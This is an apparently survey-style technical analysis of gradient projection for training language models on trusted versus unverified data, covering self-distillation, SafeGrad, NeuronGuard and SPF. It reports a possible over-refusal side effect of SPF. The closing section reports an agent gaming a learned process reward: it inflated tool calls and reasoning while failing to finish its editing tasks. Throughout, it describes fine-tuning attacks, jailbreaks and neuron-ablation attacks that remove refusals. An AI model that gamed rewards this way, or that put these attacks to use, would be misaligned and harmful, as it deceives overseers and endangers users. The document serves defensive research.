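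In other work on the same environments, success rates vary by several points between seeds. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method for agents, and trained each method with three seeds. On WebShop, one older method had a success rate of 52.1% with a spread of 6.7 points, and a version of GiGPO had 65.0% with a spread of 3.2. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports spreads of 4.7 points on ALFWorld and 4.5 on WebShop for another version of GiGPO.

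If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 6.4. The WebShop gains of 3.6 and 3.9 points are well within one standard deviation. The 15.9-point gain on ALFWorld is about 2.5 standard deviations, so seed variation alone would rarely produce it, though these spreads were measured with different models and methods.

The significance tests in *CORD* compare only the four evaluation passes of each plain-sum model with the four passes of its projected counterpart. Yu and colleagues made 27 such comparisons for the smaller model and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 27, the next by 26 and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05.

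Six differences are significant after correction, but they include only two of the six changes in overall success, the 15.9-point gain on ALFWorld and Skill-SD's 3.6-point gain on WebShop. SDAR's WebShop gain narrowly misses significance, with a corrected p-value of about 0.06, and the two smaller ALFWorld gains are not significant even before correction. Another of the six significant differences is a drop in GRPO+OPSD's graded score on WebShop. A significant result here shows that two particular trained models differ, but not whether projection caused the difference.

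There is also reason to doubt that projection could cause gains this large when it protects the reward. In the runs where the weighted distillation gradient was about 1% as long as the reward gradient, this form of projection could change the combined gradient by at most about 1%. In a separate test at λ = 0.001, Yu and colleagues took one training step from the same saved model with each rule. At the precision they measured, protecting the reward and using the plain sum changed the token probabilities identically.

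Thousands of tiny corrections could still add up to an improvement. But an agent generates its own training data, so a tiny change in probability can alter one action and then everything that follows it. Two runs with the same seed would soon diverge, and comparing them would be like comparing runs with different seeds.

The training records offer some support for projection. Over iterations 101 to 148, SDAR's success on WebShop training tasks averaged 57.1% with projection and 50.0% without, and episodes were about one turn shorter with projection. For the larger model with Skill-SD on ALFWorld, success averaged 76.0% with projection and 61.0% without. Because these averages cover many iterations, a lucky final checkpoint is unlikely to explain the differences, but a lucky training run still could.

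*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) measures success in these environments more reliably, by averaging the last five scheduled evaluations of each run and then averaging over three seeds. Even three seeds would be too few for gains as small as those in *CORD*. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level would take about 10 runs per method if the spread between runs were 3.2 points, and about 20 if it were 4.5.

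Another concern is that baseline scores for SDAR differ between papers. *PCSD* (2026) reports that SDAR without projection scores 84.4% on ALFWorld and 67.2% on WebShop with the same 3-billion-parameter model, both higher than Yu and colleagues' results with projection. For the 7-billion-parameter model, *AgentOPSD* (2026) lists SDAR at 85.9% on ALFWorld, while *CORD* lists it at 68.9%.

These comparisons are rough because the WebShop figures come from 128 tasks instead of 500. *PCSD* and *AgentOPSD* also give identical results for the smaller model in every ALFWorld category, so they probably report the same run. Still, projection may help less with a recipe that already works this well.

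### Batch size and averaging

In a further ALFWorld experiment, projection sometimes did worse than the plain sum. Yu and colleagues took one SDAR model after 90 iterations and trained it for five more, with different mini-batch sizes and ways of averaging the loss. In all runs, they applied projection only when the gradients conflicted. The table gives average success in percent.

| Averaging | Mini-batch size | Plain sum | Reward protected | Distillation protected |
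|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each micro-batch | 64 | 53.98 | 57.55 | 57.42 |
| Equal weight per token | 32 | 52.52 | 57.46 | 49.22 |
| Equal weight per token | 64 | 59.11 | 57.33 | 61.03 |
| Equal weight per token | 128 | 61.81 | 58.10 | 55.86 |
| Equal weight per episode | 64 | 60.99 | 61.77 | 57.42 |

Projection that protected the reward scored lower than the plain sum in two of the five settings, and projection that protected distillation scored lower in three. Averaged over the five settings, protecting the reward scored 0.8 points higher than the plain sum. The largest loss was 5.95 points (95% interval 0.96 to 11.13), when projection protected distillation with mini-batches of 128. That interval reflects variation between tasks for one seed, not between training runs.

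With equal weight per token, the plain sum improved as mini-batches grew, while the reward-protected runs stayed between 57% and 58.1%. Perhaps projection helps when gradients are noisy and becomes unnecessary when larger batches average out the noise. We can't tell from this experiment, because larger mini-batches also meant fewer updates, which fell from 616 to 150 under distillation protection, for example. The main ALFWorld runs are evidence against this explanation, since they used mini-batches of 256 and projection still performed better.

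### Protecting reinforcement learning from demonstrations

A reward gradient can be worth protecting even when the other gradient comes from an equally trustworthy source. *CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to operate phone apps from screenshots. The models learned seven categories of app one after another, without access to data from earlier ones. For each step, GRPO sampled eight actions and rewarded those that matched the recorded correct one. If none earned the full reward, training also included a supervised loss on the correct action.

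Both gradients here come from checked data, so there is no reason to trust one more than the other. When they conflict, Yao and colleagues project the supervised gradient and leave the GRPO gradient unchanged, because they found that GRPO causes less forgetting. After the model had learned all seven categories through supervised training, its accuracy on shopping apps had dropped from 79.8% to 70.5%. With GRPO instead, it was still 79.6%.

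Part of that difference may come from the settings. Supervised training used a learning rate ten times as high and lacked GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model. When Yao and colleagues added that penalty to supervised training, average forgetting on the earlier categories fell from 5.7 accuracy points to 1.0, compared with 0.6 for GRPO.

The protected gradient also has no direct connection to the old apps, because it comes only from the category the model is currently learning. To first order, projection preserves progress on the new category's reward and on the penalty. It can reduce forgetting only to the extent that following the GRPO gradient happens to preserve old skills.

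The measured benefit of projection was small. The table shows the percentage of correct steps, averaged over the seven categories, as Yao and colleagues added parts of the method to a 3-billion-parameter model. The adaptive weight raises λ at the start of each category and lowers it as the model's predictions become more certain.

| Training method | Correct steps (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 81.53 |
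| GRPO with demonstrations after failed attempts | 81.90 |
| The same, with projection | 82.10 |
| The same, with adaptive weight but no projection | 82.23 |
| The same, with projection and adaptive weight | 82.33 |

Projection added 0.20 points without the adaptive weight and 0.10 points with it. With the weight, the share of tasks in which every step was correct rose from 37.62% to 38.03%. Average forgetting was 0.05 points with projection alone and 0.02 with both projection and the adaptive weight. The full method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 1.0 points in all three category orders that Yao and colleagues tried. However, the ablation includes only one order and no measure of variation between runs, so a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

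In self-distillation, developers do have a reason to put the reward first, because it is more trustworthy than the self-teacher, and they can act on this before computing any gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* that a self-teacher can favour plausible next tokens even in the middle of a wrong answer, so distillation may encourage an answer that the reward discourages. Their method samples eight answers to each problem and applies distillation only to those that score above the group's average, so it applies none when all eight are wrong.

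Projection in *CORD* has no such switch, so when rewards tie throughout a mini-batch, the self-teacher's signal passes through almost unchanged.

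## Does projection work when a small trusted set faces a large unverified one?

Projection has done well in published experiments of this kind, but several also changed other parts of training, and most used projection to protect a behaviour the model already had. The gains were smallest in the experiment closest to learning from self-generated data.

### Sixteen real examples per class

In 2024, Guo and colleagues tested one-sided projection on seven tasks that involve comparing two texts. Two of the tasks are to decide whether the texts mean the same thing, and the other five are to identify a logical relation, such as whether one text follows from the other. The researchers used prompt tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. For T5-large, this meant training 102,000 parameters instead of 770 million.

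Each task had only 16 real examples per class, for a total of 32 or 48. At every step, Guo and colleagues paired a synthetic batch with a real one and projected the synthetic gradient if it conflicted with the real gradient. They repeated the experiment with five random draws of real examples.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven tasks. Flan-T5-large is a version of T5-large trained to follow instructions. FewGen and DawGen are two ways of adapting the model that generates the synthetic data. DawGen also pushes texts with the same label to be similar and texts with different labels to be different.

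| Model and generator | Synthetic data only | Real data pooled in | Real and synthetic batches paired | Paired, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, FewGen | 49.7 | 50.4 | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| T5-large, DawGen | 53.7 | 53.9 | 60.0 | 62.4 |
| Flan-T5-large, FewGen | 69.9 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| Flan-T5-large, DawGen | 71.5 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 77.2 |

Pooling the real examples with the synthetic ones added little, because the synthetic examples outnumbered them. Pairing the batches added another 1.8 to 9.1 points, and projection added a further 1.7 to 2.4. In three of the four rows, how often the model saw trusted data mattered more than whether the trusted and synthetic gradients conflicted.

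The gain from projection was small but consistent. Projection raised accuracy in 25 of the 28 combinations of task, model and generator, and lowered it by less than 0.6 points in the other three. The combinations share real examples and synthetic sets, so they are not 28 independent tests, but they are still better evidence than single runs like those in *CORD*. Some of the gain could come from a difference in weighting, because the projected update also multiplies the synthetic gradient by an adjustable factor, while the paired baseline merges the two batches into one.

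Projection did not make up for poor synthetic data. On SNLI, a three-class task, T5-large reached only 46.8% with DawGen and projection. Two methods that first trained the vectors on a large dataset of real, labelled examples from elsewhere reached 78.8% and 82.1%.

The test examples came from the same datasets as the real training examples, so the results show that projection helped the model learn the task that the trusted examples define. They provide little evidence about side effects. Prompt tuning can cause few of these anyway, because the language model stays fixed and each set of vectors serves a single task.

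### When the unverified data comes from a user

Research on safe fine-tuning deals with a similar imbalance. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may contain harmful requests with answers that comply. Training on a few of these can stop the model from refusing such requests. To prevent this, the company can keep a small trusted set of harmful requests paired with refusals. The gradient from this set is the protected gradient a, and the gradient from the customer's data is the candidate b.

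Safe fine-tuning uses the same projection formula as training on self-generated data. It also has the same practical problem, because nobody has checked the larger source, which contains both useful and damaging examples. But safe fine-tuning is an easier test of projection in two ways.

Bad examples are more likely than a model's own mistakes to conflict with the trusted set. A compliant answer and a refusal are opposite responses to the same kind of request, so training on one makes the other less likely. The model's mistakes may not conflict, because they share most of their text with correct answers or fall outside the topics of the trusted set.

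The model also refuses harmful requests before fine-tuning, so training only has to preserve this behavior. When trusted data has to teach something new, such as harder mathematics, preventing interference is not enough, because the trusted gradient must also move the model to a level of performance it has never reached. A customer's dataset stays fixed during training, whereas errors in self-generated data can reinforce themselves.

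### How much of SafeGrad's benefit comes from projection?

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the share of harmful examples in a user's dataset of 1,000 examples. The rest came from an ordinary task, which in most runs was deciding whether a film review is positive. The trusted set had 100 safety examples. At each step, their method draws a batch from each set and applies one-sided projection if the two gradients conflict.

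They then gave the fine-tuned model 1,000 harmful requests and used another model to judge its answers. The table shows the percentage of Gemma-3-4B's answers judged unsafe, with the share of harmful training data at the top of each column. The last column gives accuracy on the film reviews, averaged over the five shares.

| Method | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
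| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Safety examples mixed into the user's data | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

Mixing in safety examples works about as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data is harmful, but it protects less as that share grows, while SafeGrad's protection hardly changes. SafeGrad lowers task accuracy by about 0.6 points. It also had low average rates of unsafe answers on Llama-3-8B (2.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (5.8%).

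Besides projection, SafeGrad uses a safety loss that measures how far the model's token probabilities on the safety examples have moved from those of the original model, instead of training on the text of a refusal. The two models are identical at the start of fine-tuning, so this loss and its gradient are zero and projection has no effect. Once the model has moved, the gradient points back towards the original model's behaviour on those examples, and projection removes the part of the user gradient that would push the model further away.

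This protected signal is close to self-distillation, since its targets are the probabilities of a frozen copy of the model. Nobody has checked these targets token by token, but they are useful here because the original model already refuses reliably. A developer who wants a model to solve problems it currently gets wrong has no such copy for it to imitate.

Yi and colleagues also ran SafeGrad with an ordinary loss on the refusal text. With 20% harmful data, this version gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the requests, compared with 32.7% for simple mixing and 4.4% for full SafeGrad. The new loss accounts for 7.3 points of the 28.3 percentage-point difference between simple mixing and full SafeGrad.

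The other 21 points can't be attributed to projection alone, because SafeGrad also changes how much weight the safety examples get. When 100 safety examples are mixed with 1,000 others, a batch of ten contains fewer than one safety example on average. SafeGrad instead computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it the same weight as the user gradient. In most of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, this change helped more than projection did. *SafeGrad* does not include a run with paired batches and no projection, which would separate the two effects, or a run with the new loss and no projection, which would show whether that loss needs projection.

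The measured cosines between the user and safety gradients are not enough to determine how much projection would help, because that also depends on the gradients' lengths. The cosine was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. If the gradients were equally long, a cosine of −0.05 would reduce the first-order progress their sum makes on the safety loss by only 5%, and projection would help little. But the gradient of SafeGrad's safety loss is short while the model is still close to the original, so the same cosine could then cancel much more of the progress, or all of it.

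The harmful examples, trusted examples and test requests all came from versions of one collection, BeaverTails, so the trusted gradient was about as well suited to detecting the harmful data as it could be. Conflict may therefore be a less reliable measure of how much of a dataset is bad than the steady fall in the cosine suggests. The results show that a model continues to refuse the kinds of request in its safety examples. They are weaker evidence about other requests, and they do not address other kinds of bad data, such as wrong answers to the user's own task.

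### Should the protected side be chosen at random?

SafeGrad always protects the trusted gradient. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead alters one of the two conflicting gradients, chosen at random. The method is meant to protect models from jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and from an attack that switches off the neurons most involved in refusing. During fine-tuning, it repeatedly finds those neurons, switches them off and trains the model to refuse without them.

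They give two reasons for the random choice. Altering only one gradient avoids shrinking the update unnecessarily, and choosing it at random ensures that neither objective is consistently disadvantaged.

The first reason does not hold for mild conflicts. Projecting both gradients shortens each one, but the shortened gradients no longer oppose each other, so their sum can be longer. With a = (2, 0) and b = (−1, 2), the update has length 3.2 when both are projected and about 2.8 when only one is. For gradients of equal length, projecting both gives the shorter update only if the cosine is below about −0.78. The average cosines in *SafeGrad* were all well above that.

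The concern for fairness makes sense in the setting Gao and colleagues study. Their user data consists of ordinary tasks with correct labels, so both gradients come from data the model should learn. But if one source is unverified, choosing at random which gradient to project removes part of the trusted gradient in half of all conflicts. Noise in the trusted batch doesn't justify choosing at random, because the choice doesn't depend on whether a conflict comes from that noise or from errors in the unverified data.

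Gao and colleagues compared three versions of their method on the film-review task, using Llama-3.1-8B and averaging over ten seeds. The table gives percentages, and lower attack figures are better.

| Treatment of conflicts | Success of five jailbreaks | Success of the neuron attack | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10–15 | 80 | 59 |
| Both gradients projected | 6–17 | 22 | 66 |
| One gradient projected, chosen at random | 0–1 | 4 | 92 |

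The random version is far better on every measure, but the geometry of projection cannot explain why. When gradients conflict, its average update is halfway between those of the other two versions, so to first order its results should fall between theirs, with an accuracy of 59% to 66%.

The plain sum's result is also odd, because guessing would score about 50% on this task and fine-tuning without a defence scored 93%. The neuron attack still succeeded 80% of the time, although the model should have become safe if the safety loss had overpowered the task. Failing at both objectives looks more like unstable training than a trade-off. One possible cause is that the learning rate and other settings suited the full method better than its variants. The version that projects both gradients may also have projected them even when they agreed, since the paper describes it as doing so at every step.

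None of the variants always protects the safety gradient, so the experiment cannot show that a random choice is better than always protecting the trusted side. SafeGrad allows an indirect comparison because it always protected the safety gradient on the same film-review task. Its accuracy was only 0.6 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, so this did not cause the neglect of the user's task that random choice is supposed to prevent.

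The evaluation in *NeuronGuard* differs more from the trusted set than SafeGrad's does. The safety examples came from BeaverTails, while the test requests came from StrongREJECT and were disguised by several kinds of jailbreak. The low attack success rates show that refusal carried over to new requests and wordings. The neuron attack differs less from training, which had already exposed the model to very similar damage. Even when Gao and colleagues let an attacker use a different method to find the neurons, the attack succeeded only 5% of the time.

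### How small can the trusted set be?

The number of trusted examples mattered very little in *SafeGrad* with the full method. The share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.5% and 4.6% with 10 to 200 safety examples, a difference that chance could easily produce with 1,000 test requests. With the ordinary refusal loss, the share was 31.5% with ten examples, and Yi and colleagues needed at least 100 for results comparable to the full method's.

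Memorization may explain this difference. Training lasted about 1,000 steps, so the model could train on each of the ten refusals up to 1,000 times. Once it has memorized them, the refusal loss is close to zero and its gradient contains little information about refusing other requests. The loss that compares whole probability distributions is harder to reduce by memorizing a few sentences.

*NeuronGuard* needed more data. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, the jailbreaks succeeded 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 0% to 1% with 750 of each. Increasing the trusted set to 2,500 of each reduced the neuron attack's success rate from 4% to 1%, but also lowered task accuracy from 92% to 89%.

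At the other extreme, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, claim that one example is enough. Theirs is the question "How can I bypass safety checks?" followed by a short refusal. Their method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), works as follows:

1. Compute the user gradient on a batch of 64 examples and the safety gradient on the single example, both at the current parameters.
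2. If their inner product is zero or positive, apply the user gradient unchanged.
3. If it is negative, find the ten or so strongest directions of the safety gradient in each weight matrix, and remove everything in the user gradient that lies along them.
4. Apply only the corrected user gradient, without adding the safety gradient.

This removes more than the usual one-sided projection does. Suppose the safety gradient for a small weight matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and the user gradient has rows (−1, 5) and (3, 4). Their inner product is −2, so one-sided projection would change the −1 to 0 and keep the rest. SPF removes the whole first row, including the 5, which did not oppose the safety gradient. The claim about one example therefore applies to this stronger projection and might not hold for one-sided projection.

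Zhang and colleagues justify the method with gradient measurements. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 85% of the safety gradient's squared length, compared with 45% for a maths gradient and 35% for a gradient from database code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions from one safety example also overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch.

Some of this concentration may have little to do with safety. Each token in a text contributes at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short text can produce only a few. Refusals tend to be short and similar to each other. Showing that the shared directions are specific to refusing would require comparing them with those from a short, unrelated exchange.

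The training results are strong. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama answered 1.5% and Mistral-7B answered 23.6%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, ordinary | Llama, SPF | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 | 1.9 | 98.5 | 24.0 |
| Maths problems | 7.6 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
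| Database code | 28.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 4.2 |

Accuracy on the maths and code tasks stayed within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning. Because SPF differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in the projection, this comparison isolates the effect of projection better than those in *SafeGrad*. In a further test on maths data with harmful examples added, Llama answered none of the harmful requests after SPF, compared with 29.4% when the researchers instead mixed 1,000 safety examples into the data.

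On harmful data, SPF returned each model almost exactly to its starting point. On maths and code, it made the models refuse more than they had before fine-tuning, even though it never trains on the safety example. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the conflict-only gate, which removes the refusal-weakening effect of user gradients but leaves gradients that strengthen refusal unchanged. The same mechanism could make a model refuse too much. The task scores rule out refusals of maths and database questions, but they do not cover harmless questions that sound dangerous.

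SPF did better with one safety example than the ordinary refusal loss did with ten in *SafeGrad*. The models, data and tests differ, but part of the reason may be that SPF uses its example only to decide what to remove from the gradient. SPF doesn't train the model on the example directly, so the model has less opportunity to memorize it.

When Zhang and colleagues tested their claim by changing the safety example, what the example covered mattered more for refusal than the number of examples. Three different examples with generic wording, such as a question about how to cause damage, each worked about as well as averaging the gradient over a batch of 64. Examples about one type of harm, such as breaking into a Wi-Fi network, protected well against requests of that type but did not always protect against others.

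The test requests came from a collection called HEx-PHI, and the researchers made sure it contained none of the examples in this comparison. Protection therefore extended to requests the method had not used. It was less complete for requests that looked very different from the safety example. After fine-tuning on code with SPF, the most effective jailbreak for each model succeeded 17.6% of the time on Llama and 33.6% on Mistral, compared with 73.5% and 96.9% for the original models under the same attacks.

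One generic refusal example can stand in for many because refusal is nearly the same behaviour whatever the request. Solving problems correctly takes different skills in different subjects, so a checked algebra solution provides no general direction for correctness that would also protect geometry or programming. A trusted set for those subjects would probably need examples of each skill that the unverified data could damage.

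## Does projection keep a model from being pulled away from verified targets?

Projection only partly keeps a model from being pulled away from verified targets. When trusted data covers a behaviour and gives a clear gradient, projection stops self-generated data from pushing the model the other way. It does not stop the model from changing in ways that the trusted data does not measure, and it protects less as the model fits that data more closely. Both limits appear even in a model with two parameters.

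### A worked example

Call the parameters x and y, and let the two losses be

trusted loss = x²/2

self-generated loss = ((x − 2)² + (y − 3)²)/2

The trusted loss is lowest at x = 0 for any value of y, while the self-generated loss is lowest at x = 2 and y = 3. Their gradients are a = (x, 0) and b = (x − 2, y − 3), respectively. The inner product of the gradients is x(x − 2), so they conflict whenever x is between 0 and 2.

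Suppose training starts at x = 1.5 and y = 0. The equal-weight sum settles at (1, 3), halfway between the two preferred values of x. One-sided projection removes the first entry of b, leaving the update (x, y − 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks x by 10% and moves y 10% closer to 3. After 50 steps, x is about 0.008 and y is about 2.98.

With PCGrad, the result depends on the starting point. If x is 1.5 and y is already 3, the gradients are (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). They point in opposite directions, so both corrected gradients are zero and the model doesn't move. This is one of the two outcomes that the theorem by Yu and colleagues (2020) allows. With a very small learning rate, x falls to about 0.66 if y starts at 0, and to about 1.15 if y starts at 2. Training stops when y reaches 3 because the gradients then differ only along x, where they point in opposite directions.

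The table shows where each method ends up when it starts from (1.5, 0). The last two columns add the error in y, (y − y*)²/2, to the trusted loss. Here y* is the value the developer would want if someone had checked.

| Method | Final x | Final y | Trusted loss | Full loss if y* = 3 | Full loss if y* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.5 | 0 | 1.13 | 5.63 | 1.13 |
| Trusted data only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
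| Plain sum | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| PCGrad | 0.66 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 4.72 |
| One-sided, trusted gradient protected | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

One-sided projection gives the best possible result when the self-generated data is right about y, but if that data is wrong, the model ends up four times worse than before training, even though its loss on the trusted data is perfect.

A smaller mixing weight also limits the damage to x, but it slows all learning from the second source. Hsieh and colleagues show this with nearly the same pair of losses. In the example here, a weighted sum settles at x = 2λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 0.01 brings x to about 0.02. But each step then closes only 0.1% of the gap between y and 3, instead of 10%. One-sided projection brings x to 0 at any weight, so the developer can keep λ large enough for y to move reasonably fast.

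### Movement that the trusted loss does not register

The second entry of a is 0 everywhere in the example, so neither the gate nor the strength of the projection affects y. In a language model, x might stand for skill at the kinds of algebra problem in the trusted set and y for skill at geometry. The projection would then restrict self-generated geometry solutions with a consistent mistake no more than correct ones.

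Large models leave much more room for such movement. One protected gradient rules out at most one direction per step, so in a model with 3 billion parameters, the self-generated gradient can still act in the other 2,999,999,999. Most of these directions probably matter little for any given task, but projection does not identify the ones that matter.

Projection protects more of a model's behavior when it uses several reference gradients instead of one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this with the roles reversed, modifying the safety gradient to protect general abilities. The method computes reference gradients from several sets of examples that represent those abilities, updates them every few steps, and removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along them. The paper describes its result as local, first-order, and specific to the chosen reference losses, and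 warns against treating it as a guarantee for every ability.

A developer therefore can't judge drift from the trusted loss alone. In the example, the trusted loss falls smoothly to zero while y moves from 0 to 3. Only a verified test that depends on y would reveal the change.

### The trusted gradient shrinks as the model improves

The protected gradient a is (x, 0), so it shrinks as x approaches 0. This shrinking would be harmless if training could compute a exactly, because projection depends on the direction of a, not its length.

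At x = 0, a is zero, so there is no direction to protect and b passes through unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, b moves x from 0 to 0.2. On the next step, a is (0.2, 0), the gradients conflict again, and x starts to shrink. The model stays close to the trusted optimum but never settles exactly there. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* reaches a similar conclusion for its own method, which ranks objectives by priority. With that method, training can't stop at a point where two non-zero gradients cancel, as it can with PCGrad, but it also never settles if the losses have no stationary point in common.

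Batch noise makes the problem more serious, because the noise does not shrink along with the true gradient. Suppose y has reached 3 and each trusted batch gives the gradient x plus noise of length s, with the noise confined to parameters that neither loss depends on. Projecting against this noisy gradient removes only a share x²/(x² + s²) of the opposing pull. When x is large, the share is close to 1. As x shrinks, so does the share, and x stops falling when the trusted gradient balances the pull that remains:

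x = (2 − x) × s²/(x² + s²)

With projection, x settles at 0 when there is no noise, at about 0.25 when s = 0.1, about 0.77 when s = 1 and about 0.95 when s = 3. With the plain sum, it settles at 1. With enough noise, projection therefore has almost no long-run effect, even though it removes the whole conflict with each batch.

Hsieh and colleagues derive that when the main gradient is nearly all noise, spread evenly over p parameters, a gate that always projects removes on average only 1/p of the auxiliary gradient. With millions of parameters, the update is therefore practically the plain sum of the two gradients. Consistent with this, PCGrad and a one-sided method that projected against the current batch behaved much like plain mixing in every experiment, and Hsieh and colleagues suggest that noise in the main gradient is the reason.

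Their remedy is the moving average of past main gradients described earlier. In the example with s = 1, averaging that cuts the noise variance by a factor of 199 would lower the resting point from 0.77 to about 0.20. But when Hsieh and colleagues trained a small language model, giving each new gradient a weight of 0.001 made the average change so slowly that it was out of date, and both losses were worse. A weight of 0.9 left so much noise that training followed almost the same path as plain mixing. Weights of 0.01 and 0.1 worked better.

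They also prove that, with averaging, the main gradient approaches zero over a long run. The proof covers plain gradient steps with bounded gradients and a learning rate that is smaller for longer runs. This result goes beyond the one-step guarantee, but it applies only to the main loss. In the example, x would approach 0, but the self-generated data could still move y to any value.

The same problem is worse with verifiable rewards, because GRPO gets no signal when all the rewards in a group are equal. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight are correct in 43% of cases. At a success rate of 98%, this rises to 85%. The better the model does on its trusted problems, the more often the learned signal acts without a reward gradient to oppose it. The reward gradient returns when the model starts to fail, but by then the model has lost some of the skill.

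### Memorizing a small trusted set

The protected gradient can also shrink to almost nothing if the model memorizes the trusted examples without learning the task. This may have happened in SafeGrad with the ordinary refusal loss. If the model gives the correct token in a memorized answer a probability of 99.9%, the gradient for that token's score has size 0.001, compared with 0.5 at a probability of 50%. The remaining gradient mostly concerns the exact wording of the memorized examples, so its direction is a poor guide to which updates would damage the skill.

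A larger trusted set helps because the model takes longer to memorize it and its gradient better estimates the true one. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) found that in image-recognition tests, models with more stored examples retained more of their first task, which the paper attributes partly to a more accurate reference gradient. Adding freshly checked examples in every round would also help keep the gradient from shrinking.

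Despite the risk of memorization, a small set can be more useful for direct training than as a constraint alone. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) compared A-GEM, which uses stored examples only to correct the new task's gradient, with ordinary training on both the stored examples and the new data. Direct training gave better results, even with a very small store. It moves the model back towards the old task at every step, while a constraint acts only when the gradients conflict. The update a + b′ combines direct training with the constraint.

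Hsieh and colleagues combined a large source with a small, better one, but they protected the gradient from the large one. Their main loss came from 30 million pieces of general web text, and their auxiliary loss came from 20,000 news articles, which were too few to train on alone without severe overfitting. Their good results therefore do not show that a moving average works when the protected gradient comes from the small source.

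### Curvature over many steps

A self-generated gradient that is harmless at first can start to conflict with the trusted loss as the parameters change. This happens if the trusted loss is still x²/2, training starts at (0, 0) and the self-generated loss is now −y − xy. The self-generated gradient is (−y, −1 − x), which is (0, −1) at the start, so the first step changes only y. As y grows, the first entry of the gradient becomes negative, so later steps increase x. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, then for small t, y is about t, x is about t²/2 and the trusted loss is about t⁴/8, so doubling the length of training multiplies x by about 4 and the trusted loss by about 16.

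Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training under three conditions:

- The protected behaviour depends mainly on a few directions, along which the loss curves sharply.
- The fine-tuning gradient is almost at right angles to those directions at the start.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards them.

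They use the result to explain why models can lose their refusals after training on harmless data, and why the failure can look sudden. They also argue that projection only avoids the sensitive directions as they were at one point in training, unless those directions are continually updated.

The theorem describes training without projection. In the example, removing the first entry of the gradient at every step would keep x at 0 throughout. A fixed projection can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate as the parameters change. One-sided projection has an advantage in that case because it recomputes a at each step, but a first-order method can't detect the drift before it starts. At (0, 0) the trusted loss is at its minimum, so a is zero and projection does nothing until x has moved. The conflict-only gate would then stop the drift almost immediately if the gradients were exact, but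 with noisy gradients x has to grow until its gradient can be distinguished from the noise.

The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and measured how far the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the parameters, the overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. They did not measure the curvature term, which would have taken too much computation, so the growth rate remains a theoretical prediction.

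### A learned reward that stopped an agent from finishing

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) describe how a learned signal pulled a model away from its task over the course of a run. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The tasks were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and a final stage called Fine Cut, which adds dialogue, music and transitions. The model had at most 100 turns to inspect the footage with its tools and deliver a result.

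The outcome reward scored the delivered work. A program scored the choice and order of shots by comparing the result with the real trailer. A language model supplied part of the score for trimming and all of the score for Fine Cut, so only some of the outcome reward is strictly verified.

In some runs, Zhao and colleagues added a process reward. Another language model rated each turn +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it made progress, and GRPO combined these ratings with the outcome reward at a weight of 0.5. The table shows results on 81 tasks from films not used in training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the "Cut off" column gives the share of attempts that reached the limit on turns or text before finishing.

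| Training | Overall score | Choosing shots | Fine Cut | Cut off (%) | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 1.5 | 61.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.3 | 52.2 |
| With process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 44.1 | 165.8 |
| With process reward, weight reduced to 0 | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 6.2 | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30 of 50. The agent looked at more footage, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, all of which the judge was meant to encourage, but it often failed to deliver a result. It also did worse at choosing shots than before training, on a score that involves no language model. It scored 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every shot it was offered (0.478).

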